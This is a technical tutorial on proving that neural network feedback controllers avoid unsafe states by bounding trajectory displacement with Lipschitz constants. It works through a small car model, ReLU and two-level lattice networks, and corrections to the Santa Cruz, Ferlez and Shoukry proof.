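# Proving that a neural network controller avoids unsafe states by bounding how far its trajectories move

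## Controllers, trajectories and what "safe" means

A controller is a rule for computing a machine's next command from its current condition. Controllers range from the simple one in a thermostat to the steering software of a driverless car. In a neural network controller, the rule is a function with many numerical parameters, which engineers fit to data instead of setting by hand. These controllers often perform well, but engineers can tell little from the parameters about what the machine will do over the next few seconds. Safety verification means trying to prove mathematically that the machine will never reach a dangerous condition. One way is to bound the system's movement by showing that no run can get far enough from its starting point to reach such a condition.

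In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) use a bound of this kind in a method for repairing faulty controllers, which they try on a model of a small car. The car is a convenient example because its model fits into a few lines.

### A car, a wall and a feedback loop

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that a model needs in order to predict what happens next. For the car, the state is the position (p_x, p_y) in metres and the heading in radians. The *control input* is whatever the controller gets to choose, which for this car is only the rate of turn. Time advances in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step the state changes according to

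x(i+1) = f(x(i)) + g(x(i)) u(x(i)).

Here f gives the next state if the input is zero, g describes how strongly the input acts from the current state, and u is the neural network controller. Both f and g can be nonlinear functions of the state. The input enters only through multiplication by g, so doubling the input doubles its effect on the next state.

The car drives at a constant 0.3 metres per second and each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so it moves 3 millimetres per step in the direction of its heading. A turn command of v radians per second adds 0.01v to the heading. Suppose the car starts at (0, −0.5) with heading 0, which points along the p_x axis, and the network outputs 2 radians per second. The next state has position (0.003, −0.5) and heading 0.02. The turn does not affect p_y until the following step, when p_y increases by about 0.06 millimetres.

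The network then reads the new state and outputs a new command, which produces another state, and so on. This sequence of states is a *closed-loop trajectory*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the dynamics and the controller together as one function that takes each state to the next. This form makes it clear that once the engineer has fixed the controller, the starting state determines the entire trajectory.

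### The property to prove

In this example, a wall runs along the line p_y = 3. A safety claim about the car needs three sets of states and a number of steps.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set, X_safe | The starting states for which the claim holds | p_x from −0.25 to 0.25, p_y from −0.75 to −0.25, heading within π/8 (22.5 degrees) of the p_x axis |
| Unsafe set, X_unsafe | The states that no trajectory may enter | p_y above 3 |
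| Workspace, X_ws | The bounded region that contains all trajectories | p_x from −3 to 3, p_y from −4 to 4, heading from −π to π |
| Horizon, T | The number of steps that the guarantee covers | 7 steps, or 0.07 seconds |

The controller is safe on horizon T if, for every starting state x(0) in X_safe and every step i from 1 to T, the state x(i) lies outside X_unsafe. The definition omits step 0 because X_safe and X_unsafe share no states. The claim is false if even one of the infinitely many starting states leads to an unsafe state within T steps.

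Other researchers define the problem slightly differently. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) let the unsafe set change from step to step, as it would with a moving obstacle, and allow a bounded disturbance to push the state at every step. They also require every trajectory to reach a goal. Avoidance alone is a modest requirement, since a controller could meet it by keeping a car parked.

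The workspace differs from the other entries in the table because Santa Cruz and colleagues assume that trajectories stay inside it. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that steers by laser scanner. It treats the edge of the workspace as another obstacle, so leaving the workspace counts as a failure. It also sets no horizon, so the robot must avoid obstacles at all future times.

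Invariance is a stronger property than safety up to a horizon. A set is invariant if no trajectory leaves it once inside. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) includes invariance in its definition of a safe set. Trajectories must be able to stay in the set, and the set must lie wholly within the permitted states. For a system that moves in steps under a fixed controller, a set is invariant if a single step from any state in it lands back in it. The same is then true of every later step, so if the set contains only permitted states, trajectories that start in it are safe for all time.

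Trajectories that start in X_safe need not stay there, and in the car example some cannot. A car at the right-hand edge, p_x = 0.25, with any heading that X_safe allows, moves at least 2.8 millimetres further right in its first step. The turn command does not affect position until the following step, so the car leaves X_safe immediately under any controller. It may still be far from the wall, and the claim of safety for T steps may still be true. But the guarantee ends after T steps, and an engineer cannot simply renew it from the state the car has reached, because that state may lie outside X_safe.

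### What simulation and component tests miss

Each simulation of a controller follows one trajectory from one start, but X_safe contains infinitely many starts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for a start that leads to a failure, from verification, which must cover all starts. Falsification can show that a controller is unsafe, but a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that it is safe.

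A controller can pass a large set of simulations and still be unsafe, as Bak and Tran (2022) show in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the version they examined uses 45 neural networks in place of a very large lookup table. They simulated 1.5 million random encounters in which the two aircraft were closing vertically, and repeated this a hundred times. The average batch contained 0.07 near mid-air collisions, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none, and an engineer who ran only one batch would very likely have seen no failures.

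The system was still unsafe. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collision states in a version of the system with rounded inputs, then reran the unsafe starting states with the original networks. They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case they found later, the protected aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second, while no collision in 150 million simulated encounters of the same type involved a speed above 343 feet per second. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to commands and an intruder that flies straight, so sensor noise and slow responses did not cause the collisions.

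Another shortcut is to verify the network by itself, and researchers have put a lot of work into proving statements about its inputs and outputs. One standard statement for ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that this does not prove the aircraft safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the networks command afterwards. In one of their counterexamples, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that takes it back in.

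The same point holds for the car. Suppose it is one metre from the wall, driving straight at it, and the network responds with a steady turn of 1 radian per second. At 0.3 metres per second, the turning circle has a radius of 0.3 metres and the car misses the wall. At 3 metres per second, the radius is 3 metres and the car crashes. The network's output is the same in both cases, so no statement about that output alone can tell us which case is safe. Sun and colleagues make this criticism of testing, which usually treats the network as a component, and of simple input-output properties, which do not capture the safety of the machine the network controls.

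### ReLU networks and Lipschitz constants

A proof that covers every starting state requires reasoning about infinitely many states at once. Two facts about common neural networks make this possible.

Many neural network controllers are *ReLU networks*, which alternate between two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, as in 2x − 1. The second is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Li and colleagues give the toy example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. When x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs zero and the function equals 3. Above 0.5, the function equals 2x + 2. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.5.

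Larger networks behave in the same way. At any given input, each ReLU either passes its value through or outputs zero. For a fixed on-off pattern, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself an affine map. A network with finitely many ReLUs has finitely many patterns, so it equals an affine function wx + b on each of finitely many regions, and the pieces join without jumps. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) states this fact and its converse, that a ReLU network can reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. For example, max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a), so a = 4 and b = 7 give 4 + 3 = 7. Santa Cruz and colleagues rely on networks built from such maximums and minimums.

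The number of pieces is finite but can be enormous. Each ACAS Xu network has 6 layers of 50 neurons, which allows up to 2^300 (roughly 10^90) on-off patterns. Many of these patterns never occur for any input, but the full list is far too long to check, which is a good reason to look for a single number that bounds all the pieces at once.

The *Lipschitz constant* is such a number, defined as the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input over a given region. Any larger number is also an upper bound on this ratio, but a less informative one. For the toy function, the constant is 2. Moving x from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the output from 3.2 to 3.8, and no pair of inputs gives a higher ratio. The constant alone is enough to show that a change of 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.2.

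A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the region considered. For x², it is 2 between 0 and 1 and 20 between 0 and 10, and no finite constant works over the whole number line. The system equation multiplies g(x) by u(x), and the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions of the state can also grow with the region. This is one reason to want trajectories to stay in a bounded workspace.

A Lipschitz constant lets a finite number of checks cover an infinite set. Suppose a function must stay at or below zero throughout a region, its Lipschitz constant is 2, and every point of the region lies within 0.1 of a grid point. The function can rise by at most 0.2 between a grid point and the points nearest to it, so if it is −0.2 or lower at every grid point, it is at or below zero throughout the region. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate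 Repair* (2026) uses this argument to extend conditions from a grid of states to a whole set. Manganaris and colleagues describe a related technique for trajectories, which samples starting states densely and uses a Lipschitz constant to certify the starting states in between. Simulation can then contribute to a proof, provided the constant is a true upper bound and not a guess from the same samples.

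### Sufficient conditions

A condition is *sufficient* for safety if the system is safe whenever the condition holds, and *necessary* if the system cannot be safe without it. Simulation tests a necessary condition, because a safe controller must avoid collisions in every simulated run from X_safe. A single collision disproves safety, but no number of successful runs proves it. The displacement bound, an upper limit on how far a trajectory can get from its start, gives a condition that Santa Cruz and colleagues describe as sufficient. A controller that meets this condition is safe, but one that fails it may still be safe.

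Suppose that the nearest wall is one metre from any start in X_safe. If the displacement bound up to the horizon is 0.8 metres, no trajectory can touch the wall and the proof is complete. If the bound is 1.5 metres, it doesn't settle whether the car can hit the wall. The car might move only half a metre, because the bound can be much larger than the true movement. It might also travel the full 1.5 metres away from the wall, since the bound limits only distance, not direction.

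Looser bounds take less computation but leave more controllers undecided. Akinwande and colleagues note that standard bounds on network outputs are always valid but may be too loose to certify a property, so they split the problem into smaller cases. Li and colleagues present a verifier that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", whereas a displacement test can return only "verified" or "unknown". After an "unknown", an engineer can look for a tighter bound or search for a real failure. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu, obtained sound guarantees but no complete proof, and proposed searching for unsafe trajectories in the cases that remained open.

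## From a bound on movement to a proof of avoidance

Two numbers are enough to compute a displacement bound: the most any trajectory moves in its first step, and the most by which each step can exceed the one before it. The derivation works for any closed loop, whether or not the controller is a neural network. As before, one function, here called F, represents the system and controller together, so x(i+1) = F(x(i)).

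### Deriving the bound

Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v, which for now means the ordinary Euclidean length. The *first-step bound* β is a number such that, for every starting state in X_safe,

‖x(1) − x(0)‖ ≤ β.

The *growth factor* L is a number such that, at every later step,

‖x(i+1) − x(i)‖ ≤ L ‖x(i) − x(i−1)‖.

Any Lipschitz constant L of F can serve as the growth factor. Since x(i+1) = F(x(i)) and x(i) = F(x(i−1)), the distance between x(i+1) and x(i) is at most L times the distance between x(i) and x(i−1). This holds only if both x(i) and x(i−1) lie in the region where L is valid, which is why the proof requires trajectories to stay in the workspace.

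The second step is then at most Lβ long, the third at most L²β, and step number i at most L^(i−1)β. By the triangle inequality, the straight-line distance between two points is never more than the length of a path between them. The path from x(0) to x(T) consists of T steps, so

‖x(T) − x(0)‖ ≤ β(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

D(T) denotes the right-hand side. If β is 0.1 metres and L is 1.2, the first three steps are at most 0.1, 0.12 and 0.144 metres long, and D(3) is 0.364 metres.

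Santa Cruz and colleagues derive their bound by separating out the last step, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. Their printed sum runs up to L^T, one term further than the argument requires, which makes the bound larger but still valid.

### From the bound to safety

The *margin* d is the smallest distance between a state in X_safe and a state in X_unsafe. Suppose D(T) is less than d. If a trajectory were in an unsafe state at step T, that state would be at least d from its starting state, by the definition of the margin. But the two states are at most D(T) apart, so no such trajectory exists.

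Safety on horizon T also requires the trajectory to avoid unsafe states at every earlier step, and the true distance from the start at step T doesn't show whether it did. For example, the car from the previous section, driving at 0.3 metres per second with a steady turn of 1 radian per second, completes almost a full circle in 628 steps and ends within millimetres of its starting position. At step 314 it was 0.6 metres away, far enough to have hit a wall half a metre from the start.

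The bound avoids this problem because it adds up the lengths of the steps. No term is negative, so D(1) ≤ D(2) ≤ … ≤ D(T), and if D(T) is below the margin, so are the earlier bounds. Santa Cruz and colleagues claim safety at every step from 1 to T but write out the proof only for step T. The ordering of the bounds extends their proof to the earlier steps.

The same argument can be put in terms of sets. The *reachable set* at a given step contains every state that trajectories from X_safe can occupy at that step. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) point out in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that computing this set exactly is intractable in general. They instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set certain to contain the reachable set and possibly other states. If the over-approximation never overlaps the unsafe set, the system is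 safe. The displacement test uses a particularly simple over-approximation, the set of all states within D(T) of X_safe.

### Why the inequality must be strict

Suppose the state is a single number that increases by 1 at every step. Trajectories start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if |x| ≥ 3, so the margin is 2. Every step has length 1, so β = 1, L = 1 and D(2) = 2, which equals the margin. The trajectory that starts at 1 reaches the unsafe state 3 at step 2.

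This unsafe set is closed (it includes its boundary), so a trajectory that moves the full distance of 2 could reach an unsafe state. If the unsafe states were those with |x| > 3, a trajectory could move that far, stop at |x| = 3 and still be safe. The condition D(T) < d is sufficient for avoidance in both cases.

Santa Cruz and colleagues define unsafe sets in general as closed, yet they choose the largest growth factor they will permit by setting their bound equal to the margin. With the shorter sum, that choice would allow the failure just described, but their extra term happens to prevent it. If the sum up to L^T equals d, the true displacement is at most d − βL^T, which is less than d whenever β and L are positive. The extra term shortens the horizon by one step, since their bound for T steps equals D(T+1). In their car example, the bound could safely equal the margin even without the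 extra term, because the unsafe region p_y > 3 excludes its boundary.

### How far the guarantee can reach

How quickly D(T) grows depends mainly on whether L is below, equal to or above 1.

If L is below 1, the steps shrink and the bound D(T) approaches β/(1 − L) as T grows. If this limit is below the margin, the test succeeds for every T, so the guarantee holds for all time. If L equals 1, the bound is βT, which grows linearly. If L is above 1, the bound is β(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially.

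Solving D(T) < d for T gives the longest horizon that the test can certify. For L = 1, T must be less than d/β. For any other positive L, it must satisfy

T < ln(1 + (L − 1)d/β) / ln L.

The longest horizon that passes is the largest whole number below the right-hand side. If L is below 1 and the expression inside the logarithm in the numerator is zero or negative, every horizon passes. The table below uses β = 0.5 and a margin of 2.

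| Growth factor L | D(3) | D(10) | Longest certifiable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.999 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 7 steps |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 steps |
| 1.1 | 1.655 | 7.97 | 3 steps |
| 1.5 | 2.375 | 56.7 | 2 steps |

The test can eventually fail even when the growth factor is below 1. With L = 0.8, the bound levels off at 2.5, which is above the margin, so the test fails from step 8 onwards. With L = 1, the horizon is 3 steps rather than 4 because D(4) equals the margin.

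The formula depends on the margin and β only through their ratio, so doubling the margin helps as much as halving β. How much either change helps depends on L. When L is 1, a margin ten times as large raises the horizon from 3 steps to 39. When L is 1.5, the same change raises it only from 2 steps to 7, and another factor of ten raises it to 13. When L is well above 1, increasing the margin adds few steps, and finding a smaller L is a better way to extend the guarantee.

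### A stabilising controller that the bound counts as destabilising

Finding a small L can be hard even for a very simple system. Consider a state x that is one number, with

x(i+1) = x(i) + 0.1u and u = −5x(i).

Trajectories start in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe if |x| ≥ 3, so the margin is 2. The controller is stabilising, meaning it pushes the state towards a resting point, here zero. Substituting the controller into the system gives x(i+1) = 0.5x(i), so each step halves the state. The trajectory from x = 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never comes near an unsafe state.

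The displacement bound proves this easily if L comes from the combined equation. The first step has length 0.5|x(0)|, so β = 0.5. Each step is half as long as the one before it, so L = 0.5. The bounds are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and they stay below 1 for every T. They are exact for the trajectory from x = 1 because it moves in one direction, so its displacement equals its path length.

Now suppose that an engineer bounds the system and the controller separately. Without any input, the next state is x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The controller's Lipschitz constant is 5, and the system multiplies its output by 0.1, which adds 0.5, so L = 1.5. The first-step bound is still 0.5, but the displacement bounds for the first three steps are now 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375. The third is above the margin, so the test certifies only two steps. By step 10 the bound is almost 57, although every trajectory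 is then within 0.001 of zero.

The error comes from losing the minus sign in u = −5x. A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of distances, so it is never negative, and −5x and +5x both have a constant of 5. The true growth factor is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5, but the separate calculation can produce only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The value 1.5 is exact for the controller u = +5x, which multiplies the state by 1.5 at each step. From x = 1, the trajectory goes to 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.375, which is unsafe. Its displacements are 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375, the same numbers that the separate calculation gave for u = −5x. A method that uses only the controller's Lipschitz constant cannot distinguish the two controllers, so any guarantee it gives must hold for both, and the longest such guarantee is two steps.

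As a result, the certified horizon can shrink as the controller improves. Let u = −kx, with k between 0 and 10. A larger k returns the state to zero faster, and k = 10 does it in one step. But separate bounds give β = 0.1k and L = 1 + 0.1k, so the certified horizon falls from 11 steps at k = 1 to two at k = 5 and one at k = 10. At k = 0 the controller does nothing, so the state never moves and the test certifies every horizon.

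Santa Cruz and colleagues also build their growth factor for ReLU controllers by adding norms, so the controller's terms can only increase L. This matters most for systems with short time steps. Without control, such a system usually changes little in one step, so its own Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Adding any appreciable controller term then pushes L above 1, and the bound grows exponentially however well the controller works. The exceptions are systems that would settle quickly without control, because their own constants are low enough that L can stay below 1 after the controller's terms are added.

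### Keeping the sign

The same loss occurs in methods that track intervals of states instead of distances. In the one-dimensional example, starting states between −1 and 1 produce commands between −5 and 5. If the analysis doesn't track which command belongs to which state, it must allow for a state of 1 with a command of 5. The next three intervals are [−1.5, 1.5], [−2.25, 2.25] and [−3.375, 3.375], and the proof again covers only two steps. Jafarpour and colleagues compare this to treating the controller as an adversary that can pick the worst command in its range at every state.

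They give a two-dimensional example in continuous time. The rates of change of the state are

- −2x₁ + x₂ for x₁,
- x₁ − 2x₂ + u for x₂,

and the controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. This system returns to zero even without control, and the controller is there to speed it up. Jafarpour and colleagues look for invariant boxes, with |x₁| at most a and |x₂| at most b.

If the analysis uses only the controller's range of outputs, it cannot certify any box. At the state (0, b), the controller outputs −3b, and x₂ falls at a rate of 5b. But the range also contains +3b, the output at the opposite state (0, −b). With that output, x₂ would rise at a rate of b and leave the box. Bounding the controller separately on each edge of the box certifies boxes with a between 0.5b and 1.25b. Substituting the controller's formula into the system raises the upper limit to 2.5b.

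We can also calculate a displacement bound for the example. We approximate the motion by steps of 0.1 seconds and measure a vector by its largest entry, ignoring signs (the ∞-norm). With the controller substituted in, the system has a growth factor of 0.9, so the bound levels off. If we bound the two separately, the system contributes 0.9 and the controller 0.6, which add up to 1.5, so the bound grows without limit.

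For continuous-time systems, a standard quantity called the *matrix measure* preserves part of the sign information. It describes the growth rate over a very short step, and Kuang and Lin (2026) compare it with the matrix norm in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*. For the ∞-norm, each quantity is the largest of a set of row sums. The norm adds the absolute values of all entries in a row. The matrix measure does the same but keeps the sign of the diagonal entry. In the two-dimensional example, the closed-loop matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (−2, −5), so its norm is 7 and its matrix measure is −1. If the matrix measure is zero or negative everywhere, the distance between two trajectories never increases.

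Even this quantity keeps the signs of only the diagonal entries. Kuang and Lin show that, as a result, a stable two-dimensional linear system that oscillates faster than it decays cannot satisfy the condition for contraction (distances between trajectories shrinking at a steady rate) in the ∞-norm, even if the analyst rescales or mixes the coordinates first.

The choice of norm affects L in discrete time as well. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) makes this point about Lipschitz bounds in general, and allows norms other than the Euclidean one so that the over-approximation can be as tight as possible. Suppose the next x₁ is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and the next x₂ is 0.5x₂. All trajectories converge to zero, but a step of (0, 1) is followed by a step of (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long, so the Euclidean growth factor is above 2. If x₁ is given a tenth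 of the weight of x₂, the growth factor in the ∞-norm is 0.7. The engineer must then measure β and the margin in this weighted norm too. This makes a wall in the x₁ direction ten times closer, so a smaller L can come with a smaller margin.

Computing L for the combined loop is harder when the controller is a neural network, because there is no short formula to substitute. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) calls the closed-loop Lipschitz constant "difficult to capture" and avoids needing it by comparing a trajectory disturbed by noise with an undisturbed one that receives the same commands. In its linear example, subtracting one trajectory from the other cancels the commands, so the controller does not affect the gap between them. The displacement argument cannot use this method because it compares consecutive states of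 one trajectory, and the controller generally issues a different command at each.

Other work verifies directly that the combined loop contracts. Li and colleagues give a condition for discrete-time systems that is close to the growth-factor inequality. If two states are a small shift apart, one step of the closed loop must shrink the gap between them to less than ρ times its old size, for some ρ below 1. If the second state is the next state on the same trajectory, the old gap is the movement in one step and the new gap is the movement in the next, so ρ is a growth factor.

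Unlike the Euclidean calculation, the method of Li and colleagues requires a prior proof that the region is invariant and lets the measure of length vary from state to state. To convert the bound to Euclidean distance, an engineer needs to know how much the two measures can differ. If the new measure is always between one and three times the Euclidean length, the Euclidean displacement is at most 3β/(1 − ρ), as long as every step is small enough for the condition to apply.

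*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) carries out such a proof for an inverted pendulum, with one neural network as the controller and another defining the measure of length. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) criticises earlier verification methods for relying on Lipschitz-based sampling or on bounds that are too conservative. Its method trains the controller and the measure of length together, and keeps track of how the terms in the contraction condition depend on one another, which is information that the separate calculation discards.

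### What a failed test means

A controller that fails the test may be safe or unsafe, as u = −5x and u = +5x show. Bounded separately, they have the same β, L and margin, so both fail the test at step 3. But one is safe forever, while the other reaches an unsafe state at that step.

Provided that β and L are valid, every controller that is unsafe within the horizon fails the test, so a failure is worth investigating. But a safe controller can also fail, for several reasons. The triangle inequality bounds displacement by the full length of the path, even when the path winds. The growth factor applies the worst ratio found anywhere in the workspace to every step. And β comes from the starting state that moves furthest, while the margin comes from the one closest to the unsafe set, which may be a different state.

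A more accurate L does not remove all of these problems. The controller u = −5x, with its true growth factor of 0.5, fails the test if trajectories can start anywhere in [−2.5, 2.5]. The margin is then 0.5, but a trajectory from 2.5 moves 1.25 in its first step, so β is 1.25 and already exceeds the margin, even though that movement is directly away from the unsafe set. L accounts for the sign of the feedback, but comparing a distance with the margin still ignores the direction of travel. For this system, the displacement test can certify starting intervals only up to [−1.5, 1.5], although every start with |x| below 3 is safe.

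## The bound for ReLU controllers, tested on a car

The displacement bound uses two numbers, β and L, which both depend on the weights when the controller is a neural network. Santa Cruz and colleagues give formulas for both numbers that hold for any ReLU network. The formulas use the steepest slope and the largest constant among the network's affine pieces, so an engineer must first find the pieces, or at least bound them.

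### A network with a short list of pieces

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant from an explicit list of its pieces is generally impractical, as Fabiani and Goulart (2022) note in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, which replaces slow conventional controllers with ReLU networks. Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a network whose pieces are easy to find. The next section covers other ways to compute the constant.

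A *two-level lattice (TLL) network* computes N affine functions of the state, takes the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the largest minimum. For example, max(min(2x, 1), −1) uses the three functions 2x, 1 and −1, in two groups. It doubles x and limits the result to between −1 and 1, so x = 0.2 gives 0.4 and x = 3 gives 1.

Each affine piece of a TLL network, called a *local affine function*, is one of the N functions wx + b in the first layer, so an engineer can read them all from the weights. The car's network has N = 50 and M = 10. Some of the 50 functions may never determine the output, but including them can only increase the bound, so it stays valid.

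Let W be the largest ‖w‖ and B the largest ‖b‖ on this list. For a controller with one output, w is a row of weights and ‖w‖ is its Euclidean length. For a controller with several outputs, w is a matrix and ‖w‖ is the largest factor by which it can scale a vector's length. The capped controller has W = 2 and B = 1.

### The first step

The system equation splits the first step into two parts:

x(1) − x(0) = [f(x(0)) − x(0)] + g(x(0)) u(x(0)).

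The first part is the drift, which is how far the state moves if the input is zero. The second is the effect of the command. If R is the largest value of ‖x‖ in X_safe, the command is never larger than WR + B, which gives

β = the largest value over X_safe of ‖f(x) − x‖ + ‖g(x)‖(WR + B).

This can be far too high, because W and B may come from different pieces. If the capped controller starts anywhere between −3 and 3, the formula gives a maximum command of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, although the controller never outputs more than 1. R also depends on where the engineer places the origin, so two descriptions of the same machine can have different values of β.

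### The later steps

The growth factor must limit how much the next state changes when the current state changes. The function f contributes its own Lipschitz constant, L_f. The other part of the system equation is the product g(x)u(x), which can change because the command changes or because the same command has a different effect in the new state. To separate these causes, Santa Cruz and colleagues split the difference between the products at two states, x and y, into two parts:

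(difference in g) × u(x) + g(y) × (difference in u).

Suppose g is 0.25 and the command is 3 in one state, and g is 0.2 and the command is 4 in another. Their products are 0.75 and 0.8. The change in g accounts for (0.25 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.15 of the difference, and the change in the command accounts for 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2. These have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the bound adds their sizes because it must cover every pair of states.

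If L_g and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of g and u, the product therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_g × (largest ‖u(x)‖) + L_u × (largest ‖g(x)‖).

Two facts about ReLU networks turn this into a formula. First, the command is at most WR′ + B, where R′ is the largest ‖x‖ in the whole workspace, since later steps can start outside X_safe. Second, L_u is at most W. A straight line between two states crosses finitely many regions, and within each the output changes by at most W times the distance covered. The output is continuous across the borders, so over the whole line it changes by at most W times the line's length. Fabiani and Goulart state the exact version, that the Lipschitz constant of a continuous piecewise affine function equals the largest norm among its slope matrices.

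With G for the largest ‖g(x)‖ in the workspace, the growth factor is

L = L_f + L_g(WR′ + B) + WG.

The last term is the controller's sensitivity multiplied by the strength of its effect on the state. The middle term is zero if the input acts equally strongly everywhere.

### Two corrections to the proof

The proof in Santa Cruz and colleagues' 2021 preprint has a gap. They write the controller as w(x)x + b(x), where w(x) and b(x) come from the affine function that applies at x, and they bound the change in each part separately. But w(x) and b(x) can both jump at a border between regions, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

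The toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which equals 3 up to x = 0.5 and 2x + 2 above that, shows the problem. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.51, the part w(x)x rises from 0 to 1.02 and the part b(x) falls from 3 to 2. If g equals 1 everywhere, the printed argument wrongly limits these changes to 0.02 and zero. The jumps in the two parts cancel, so the output rises only from 3 to 3.02. Applying the product rule to the whole function u, as above, avoids this error and gives the same formula for L, so the result still holds.

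The second correction matters only for controllers with several outputs. The general formulas correctly use the norm of the full slope matrix. But when Santa Cruz and colleagues apply them to a TLL network, they treat each output as a separate network and take the largest norm of any single row. Suppose a controller has two outputs, both equal to the first coordinate of the state. Each row of its slope matrix is (1, 0), which has norm 1. If the first coordinate increases by 1, both outputs increase by 1, so the output vector moves by √2, which is more than the largest row norm.

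With m outputs, the error can reach a factor of √m. *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry with applications to high-dimensional statistics* (2017) proves that a matrix with m rows has a norm of at most √m times its largest row norm, and that some matrices reach this limit. The constants can be off by the same factor, since two constants of 1 form a vector of length √2. Multiplying both W and B by √m makes the formulas valid. The car has only one output, so its numbers do not change.

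### What the two propositions guarantee

Proposition 2 in the paper states that a trajectory from X_safe is at most

β(1 + L + L² + … + L^T)

from its start at step T. As the previous section explained, the last term is unnecessary.

Proposition 3 turns the bound into a safety test. An engineer picks two limits, β_max and L_max, such that no displacement within the resulting bound can take a state from X_safe to X_unsafe. Any ReLU controller whose β and L are within these limits is safe on horizon T. This holds because the displacement bound increases with both β and L, so a controller within both limits has a bound no larger than the one the engineer checked.

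This certifies a whole family of controllers, which is useful to an engineer who wants to change some of the weights and keep the guarantee. Santa Cruz and colleagues set β_max to the original network's β. L_max is the growth factor at which the printed sum equals the margin, and it may be much larger than the original network's growth factor.

### The car's certificate

For the car, Santa Cruz and colleagues report β = 0.0865 and a permitted L of 1.4243 for a horizon of 7 steps. The margin is 3.25, the distance from the highest starting p_y, −0.25, to the wall at 3. Position p_x and heading add nothing to the margin because the unsafe set includes all their values.

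These numbers are consistent. The sum 1 + L + … + L⁷ is about 37.56, and multiplying it by 0.0865 gives 3.25, which equals the margin to the precision of the published figures. Without the unnecessary term, the sum is about 25.67 and the bound is 2.22, so L could have risen to about 1.55 before the bound reached the margin.

Santa Cruz and colleagues do not report the network's own growth factor or compare the certificate with the car's speed, so the calculations in the rest of this section are not theirs. These calculations use only the car model and the published numbers.

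The car's drift is always 0.003, because it moves 3 millimetres per step. ‖g‖ is always 0.01, the length of a step in seconds, so the formula for β becomes 0.003 + 0.01(WR + B). A β of 0.0865 allows for turn commands of up to 8.35 radians per second, which is more than one full turn per second.

Since g is constant, L_g is zero. L_f is about 1.0015, slightly above 1 because two cars at the same point with different headings move apart. The growth factor is therefore L = 1.0015 + 0.01W. Santa Cruz and colleagues report a norm of 6.54 for the original network's matrix of slopes, and no single row can have a larger norm than the matrix. So W is at most 6.54 and L is at most 1.067, far below the permitted 1.4243. With L = 1.067, the displacement bound for 7 steps falls from 2.22 to 0.74, and the longest certifiable horizon is 19 steps.

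It is unclear where the reported value of β came from. The preprint and the published version both report β = 0.0865 for what appears to be the same network, but the preprint takes R over the workspace, where it is about 5.9, and the published version takes it over X_safe, where it is about 0.88. One of the network's pieces has a ‖w‖ of about 0.70, so the two formulas should give values at least 0.035 apart. If the preprint's formula produced 0.0865, that value limits every step within the workspace, since the drift and ‖g‖ are the same everywhere. The bound for 7 steps would then be 7 × 0.0865, or about 0.61, without a growth factor, and the test could certify 37 steps.

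### How far the car can drive

The car drives 3 millimetres per step, so it covers 0.021 metres in seven steps. The wall is at least 3.25 metres away. Even if the car could turn to face the wall after its first step, it would not reach it until step 1,084, almost 11 seconds after the start. Every controller is therefore safe over these seven steps, including an untrained network and one that always steers towards the wall.

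The certificate is true, but we learn nothing about this network from it. Santa Cruz and colleagues also report verifying X_safe over 100 iterations with NNV, a verification tool for neural networks. If an iteration is one control step, every controller would satisfy that claim too, because the car travels only 0.3 metres in 100 steps.

A longer horizon or a closer wall would not make the displacement test more informative for this model. Each step is at least 0.003 long, whatever the controller does, so any valid displacement bound that adds up step lengths is at least 0.003T over T steps. The test certifies a controller only if this bound is below the margin, so 0.003T must be below the margin too. No controller can drive the car further than 0.003T in T steps, so whenever the test certifies one controller, no controller could have reached the wall in that time.

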